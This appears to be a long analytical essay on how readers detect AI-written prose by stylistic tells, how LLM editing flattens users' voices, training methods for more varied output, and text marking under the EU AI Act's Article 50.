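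None of these experiments tested prose style, but the same reasoning applies, and an outdated list of tells would make the problem worse. Suppose 350 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a reader believes that 90% of the machine-written pages and 5% of the human-written ones contain tells. The reader would expect only about 5% of the pages without tells to be machine-written. If newer models have dropped many of the famous tells and only 30% of the machine-written pages contain any, the true figure is 28%.

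Let ρ be the fraction by which a machine-written message gains influence when readers fail to recognise it and take it for human. The average effect becomes

e(1 − dδ + (1 − d)ρ)

If the gain is a fifth of the discount, as in the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the two cancel out when one reader in six recognises the message. If fewer do, relying on tells makes people easier to persuade on average. The ratio comes from ratings of images, so it only illustrates that a small false reassurance can matter when recognition is rare.

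Senders can also remove the stylistic signs of AI writing from a message, whereas a platform decides which posts get an official label. An office worker who has a chatbot write a memo has little reason to remove these signs, but someone running a covert influence campaign has reason to. The least disguised text may therefore be the most harmless, and readers who learn from it will be badly prepared for disguised text.

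### What would a discount do to honest persuaders?

If people discount messages that sound machine-written, they will also discount some that a person wrote. The next table applies the hit rates and false alarm rates from the first round of Russell and colleagues' experiment to a message with a full effect of 10 points. It assumes that suspicion reduces that effect by 30%.

| Readers | Effect if a machine wrote it | Effect if a person wrote it |
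|---|---|---|
| Often use chatbots for writing (93% hits, 3% false alarms) | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Don't (57% hits, 52% false alarms) | 8.3 | 8.4 |

With inexperienced readers, honest writers lose almost as much influence as the machine. The real losses for policy arguments are probably smaller, because δ seems to be well below 0.3. But people can also think less of honest writers, as they did of the human creators in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*.

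The same seems to happen with photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the UK a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and thought less of its quality. But the researchers didn't control what people believed, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect that the photograph was synthetic.

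Human persuaders may attract more suspicion as they get better at persuading in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the elite debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not significant, but their writing had moved closer to the dense, well-informed style that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think revealed their chatbot as an AI. A campaigner who knows the subject well and writes carefully may attract the same suspicion without ever having used a chatbot.

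## How should developers design a model's voice?

A recognisable style does little to protect readers from persuasion, so developers have little reason to preserve one as a warning. The best voice for a model depends on whose words it is writing. A chatbot can answer questions in a consistent voice of its own with little harm, but when it drafts an email for someone else to sign, it should sound like that person, which current models do badly.

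Developers have four main policies to choose from, and they can combine them. The table gives a rough judgement of how each policy affects people.

| Policy | Readers | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove known tells | Better prose, but old lists of tells mislead them | Less suspicion, at least for a while | Cheap, but never finished |
| Widen variety | Less repetition | Drafts that sound less like everyone else's | Some risk to quality |
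| Keep a recognisable voice | A rough clue to the source | Suspicion of text they sign | A consistent product |
| Mark the source separately | A better clue, if they check | More freedom of style, but a possible disclosure penalty | Technical and legal work |

### What happens to the user's voice?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models cut pronouns even when asked for minimal edits. It also reports a trial in which 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write little or nothing, and the rest relied on it heavily.

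The heavy users' essays contained 50% fewer pronouns than the essays written without AI, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

The heavy users chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so they may have differed from the other participants to begin with, despite the random assignment. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more likely both to let the chatbot write the essay and to take no side. This objection is weaker for pronouns, since models also removed them from essays people had already finished.

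Even a small edit can change the meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku for a grammar edit, it dropped "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

Professional judgements can change too. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, the researchers compared one human review with one that a detector had classified as machine-written. The reviews classified as machine-written gave slightly higher scores (an average of 4.43, against 4.13) and commented on reproducibility more than twice as often. Someone who signs such a review may be endorsing the model's priorities as well as its wording.

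Personal stories keep more of the first person, perhaps because it is hard to describe one's own life without "I". For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and oral histories. When asked to improve the stories, the models reduced first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%. The 9% doesn't contradict the 50% in the essay trial, because that trial counted all pronouns and compared human essays with ones a chatbot had largely written.

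All three models moved each of the 13 features van Nuenen measured in the same direction. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common and words such as "because" became rarer, so narrators who had been in the middle of a crisis seemed to have already made sense of it. The results were much the same when the prompt asked the models only to "rewrite" the story.

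Asking a model to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average change by only 32%. The instruction mainly helped preserve contractions and did little to preserve first-person pronouns. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories by an average of 0.60 standard deviations per feature, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Developers evidently have some control over how heavily a model edits. However, Van Nuenen had no human editors for comparison, and a person asked to improve a rambling Reddit post would probably also add commas.

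Developers could make the smallest useful edit the default and show each change so the user can reject it. They could also judge a draft against what the user would have written with enough time and effort, which *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* proposes as the true objective. User satisfaction is a poor substitute, because the heavy users were satisfied with essays they said did not sound like them, and Baumler and colleagues' participants thought their edited drafts represented their style well when measurements suggested otherwise. A developer who tunes a model on such ratings may never notice that it makes users' writing sound less like their own.

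### Is it enough to remove the famous tells?

Removing known tells is the easiest of the four policies, and developers are already doing it. But when Claude Opus 5.5 nearly stopped using em dashes, its total number of tells fell by only 4%. The list of famous tells also keeps changing. In August 2026, Rodriguez Louro called "quietly" a significant giveaway and suggested that chatbots also overuse "genuinely", but noted that nobody had studied that word rigorously. By October, Graphite had found that "is genuinely" was much rarer in Opus 5.5.

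Some signs of AI writing are also faults, and developers should remove those even if no reader associates them with AI. Rodriguez Louro gives the example of a message from someone running late. A person might write three short sentences, while a chatbot can turn them into a paragraph that explains the traffic, expresses sincere regret and thanks the recipient for their patience. Cutting that paragraph saves the reader time, whereas the main benefit of removing an em dash from a good sentence is that the user is less likely to be accused of using AI.

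Removing the stylistic signs of AI writing from a model's prose harms readers who still rely on those signs and are reassured when they don't find them. Developers should address this by giving readers better information about where a text came from, rather than by keeping the model's prose bad.

### Can training restore variety?

A developer who wants a model to write in more than one way can change how preference tuning works. The usual objective controls both variety and closeness to the reference model with the single setting β. Slocum and colleagues split it into two:

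E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many of them. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model often gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. Raising α therefore rewards variety directly. When α equals β, the objective is the ordinary one.

For two answers, y and y′, where a proportion p of raters prefer y, the best possible model has

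π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

The table uses this formula with β = 0.1. The middle column uses the 52.4% preference for "AI words" that Juzek and Ward found, and assumes the reference model produces both versions equally often. The last column assumes raters are indifferent and the reference model produces one version only 1% of the time.

| α | Final share of the version that 52.4% prefer | Final share of the 1% version |
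|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 72% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 9% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 39% |

At an α of 1, the model no longer amplifies the raters' slight preference. But it also produces the rare version far more often, and a response may be rare because it is bad. This helps explain why increasing variety eventually lowers quality.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They compared it with raising the temperature, a common setting whose higher values make unlikely tokens more likely at each step. At a temperature of 1.4, one of ordinary DPO's stories about a doctor broke down into nonsense. With α at twice β, the new method produced two readable stories about doctors called Alanna and Emma Hughes, whereas ordinary DPO had called both of its doctors Amelia. The second of the new method's stories did, however, bring in an estranged brother without explanation.

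The researchers paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off than temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six of them. Quality still fell when they increased variety far enough. On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium questions, while extra variety helped on the hardest ones if the model had many attempts. A developer might therefore want a high α for fiction and a low one for questions with a single right answer.

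The other training remedy is to show the model more human examples. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question matched, then divided the model's rate by the rate for people. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often as people's do. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples of people's answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

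Training on too few examples can make the problem worse. One model started close to the human level, but small training sets raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before larger ones brought it back down. Tuning a model on a few hundred carefully chosen essays could similarly narrow its voice.

Neither method has solved the problem of style. Slocum and colleagues measured variety in meanings and ideas, so a model could write ten different stories about doctors and still end every paragraph with an "-ing" phrase. Skobelev and colleagues used survey answers and computer programs, with models of at most about 4 billion parameters. Their result also leaves open whose writing a model should match, and later preference tuning could narrow the model's output again. The two methods might work better together, with human examples setting the range of styles and a higher α preserving it.

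Prompting takes fewer resources than either approach. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as an imaginative poet. But prompting leaves the work to users, and van Nuenen's results suggest that simply asking a model to preserve someone's voice only partly works.

### Why not reward the model for sounding human?

A developer could also ask raters which of two responses sounds more human and tune the model on their answers. This could easily create a new uniform style. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a response with a small personal anecdote to one without. If a model included such an anecdote half the time before tuning, ordinary tuning would raise that to 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05.

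Each response might seem human by itself, but a teacher who read 30 essays would notice that every one featured a grandmother. People sound human partly because they differ from one another, and scoring one text at a time can't measure that. A developer who wants humanlike writing would do better to compare a collection of the model's texts with a collection by many people, as Skobelev and colleagues did for survey answers.

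The raters' idea of human writing may also be wrong. Untrained readers have taken personal pronouns and emotional warmth as signs of a human author, so a model tuned on their choices would probably become chattier and more confiding. Readers would learn to recognise that style too, and raters might start to reject it, much as they seem to have rejected "nuanced". This is a prediction from the formula and from what readers look for, not an experimental result. Personal anecdotes would also be false when a model speaks as itself.

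### Should a chatbot keep a recognisable voice?

A chatbot with a stable manner is easier to get used to, and users know roughly what to expect. A recognisable voice can also be part of an honest character. If a model's writing is never meant to pass for a person's, its style is consistent with the answer it would give if asked whether it is an AI.

Developers have published documents describing the characters they want their models to have. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to adapt its tone or play a persona, but not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users by lying or deliberately leaving out important information.

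Requiring a chatbot to admit that it is an AI works in a conversation, where somebody can ask, but the recipient of a cover letter can't question the chatbot that drafted it. A recognisable voice does the most harm in this kind of writing, although it might also seem most useful there. The applicant bears any suspicion, even if the chatbot only tidied up an honest account of their experience. Readers may also suspect people who write in a similar way but never used a chatbot.

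Readers' distrust would also fall more heavily on honest users, because people who want to deceive are the most likely to disguise the style. They would have more reason to do so as that distrust grew.

These objections are much weaker when the model speaks as itself, because its voice then doesn't make anyone else look dishonest. The strongest version of this policy would therefore keep the voice in the model's own answers and drop it from text that a user will sign. It won't always be clear which kind of text the model is writing, since people also paste its answers into their own work, but a request for "an email to my landlord" is almost certainly for text the user will sign.

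### Can marks and labels replace style?

Marks and labels can show where a text came from regardless of its style, so developers can improve a model's prose without removing the only clue to its source. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some of these marks and labels. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has three duties that affect text, all of which have applied in full since 2 December 2026.

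| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | The system's provider | 2 August 2026 | When this is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text and make it detectable | The system's provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | Standard editing, source code and very short outputs |
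| Visibly label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The organisation or professional that used the AI | 2 August 2026 | Text that a person has properly reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the duty to add a visible label is narrow. It doesn't apply to private individuals outside their work, or to an unpublished cover letter. An automated news site that publishes public health articles without human review would have to label them, and a quick spell-check would not count as review.

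The duty to add a machine-readable mark is much broader, and it depends partly on how heavily a model edits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, exempt spelling and grammar corrections, minor polishing and AI translations. They require a mark on rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The exemption for translation should help people who write in their first language and use AI to publish in English. But a model reversed the student's argument about self-driving cars when asked to correct grammar. A provider therefore can't tell from the request alone whether the output needs a mark, and marking all output would include text that only had its spelling corrected.

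Plain text is hard to mark. A document's metadata disappears when someone copies the words into an email. A text watermark usually slightly changes the model's word choices in a pattern that a detector can find, but the detector needs a fairly long passage, and the pattern may not survive heavy rewriting. Providers can also log what their systems produce and compare a suspect text with the log.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking in June 2026. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code recognises that no single technique meets all the legal requirements, and asks for at least two layers of marking where necessary. The options include digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and watermarks that readers can't perceive. According to the law firm PLMJ, logging suits text better than fingerprinting, but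 neither is enough by itself.

A machine-readable mark has two advantages over a recognisable style. It doesn't depend on a reader's idea of how a machine writes, so a person who uses em dashes should not trigger it. It also indicates less about the writer. The European Commission states that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A mark on a job application would show that a model had produced or changed some of the wording, but not whether the applicant's experience was real.

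The main disadvantage is that readers have to check. Under the guidelines, "first exposure" to a mark happens when somebody decides to verify a text and opens the detection tool. Most readers don't suspect AI unless something prompts them, so many will never look. Those who do may wrongly take a missing mark as proof of human authorship. The text may have come from a model whose developer ignored the rules, or someone may have removed the mark. For the same reason, a missing mark can't clear a wrongly accused writer.
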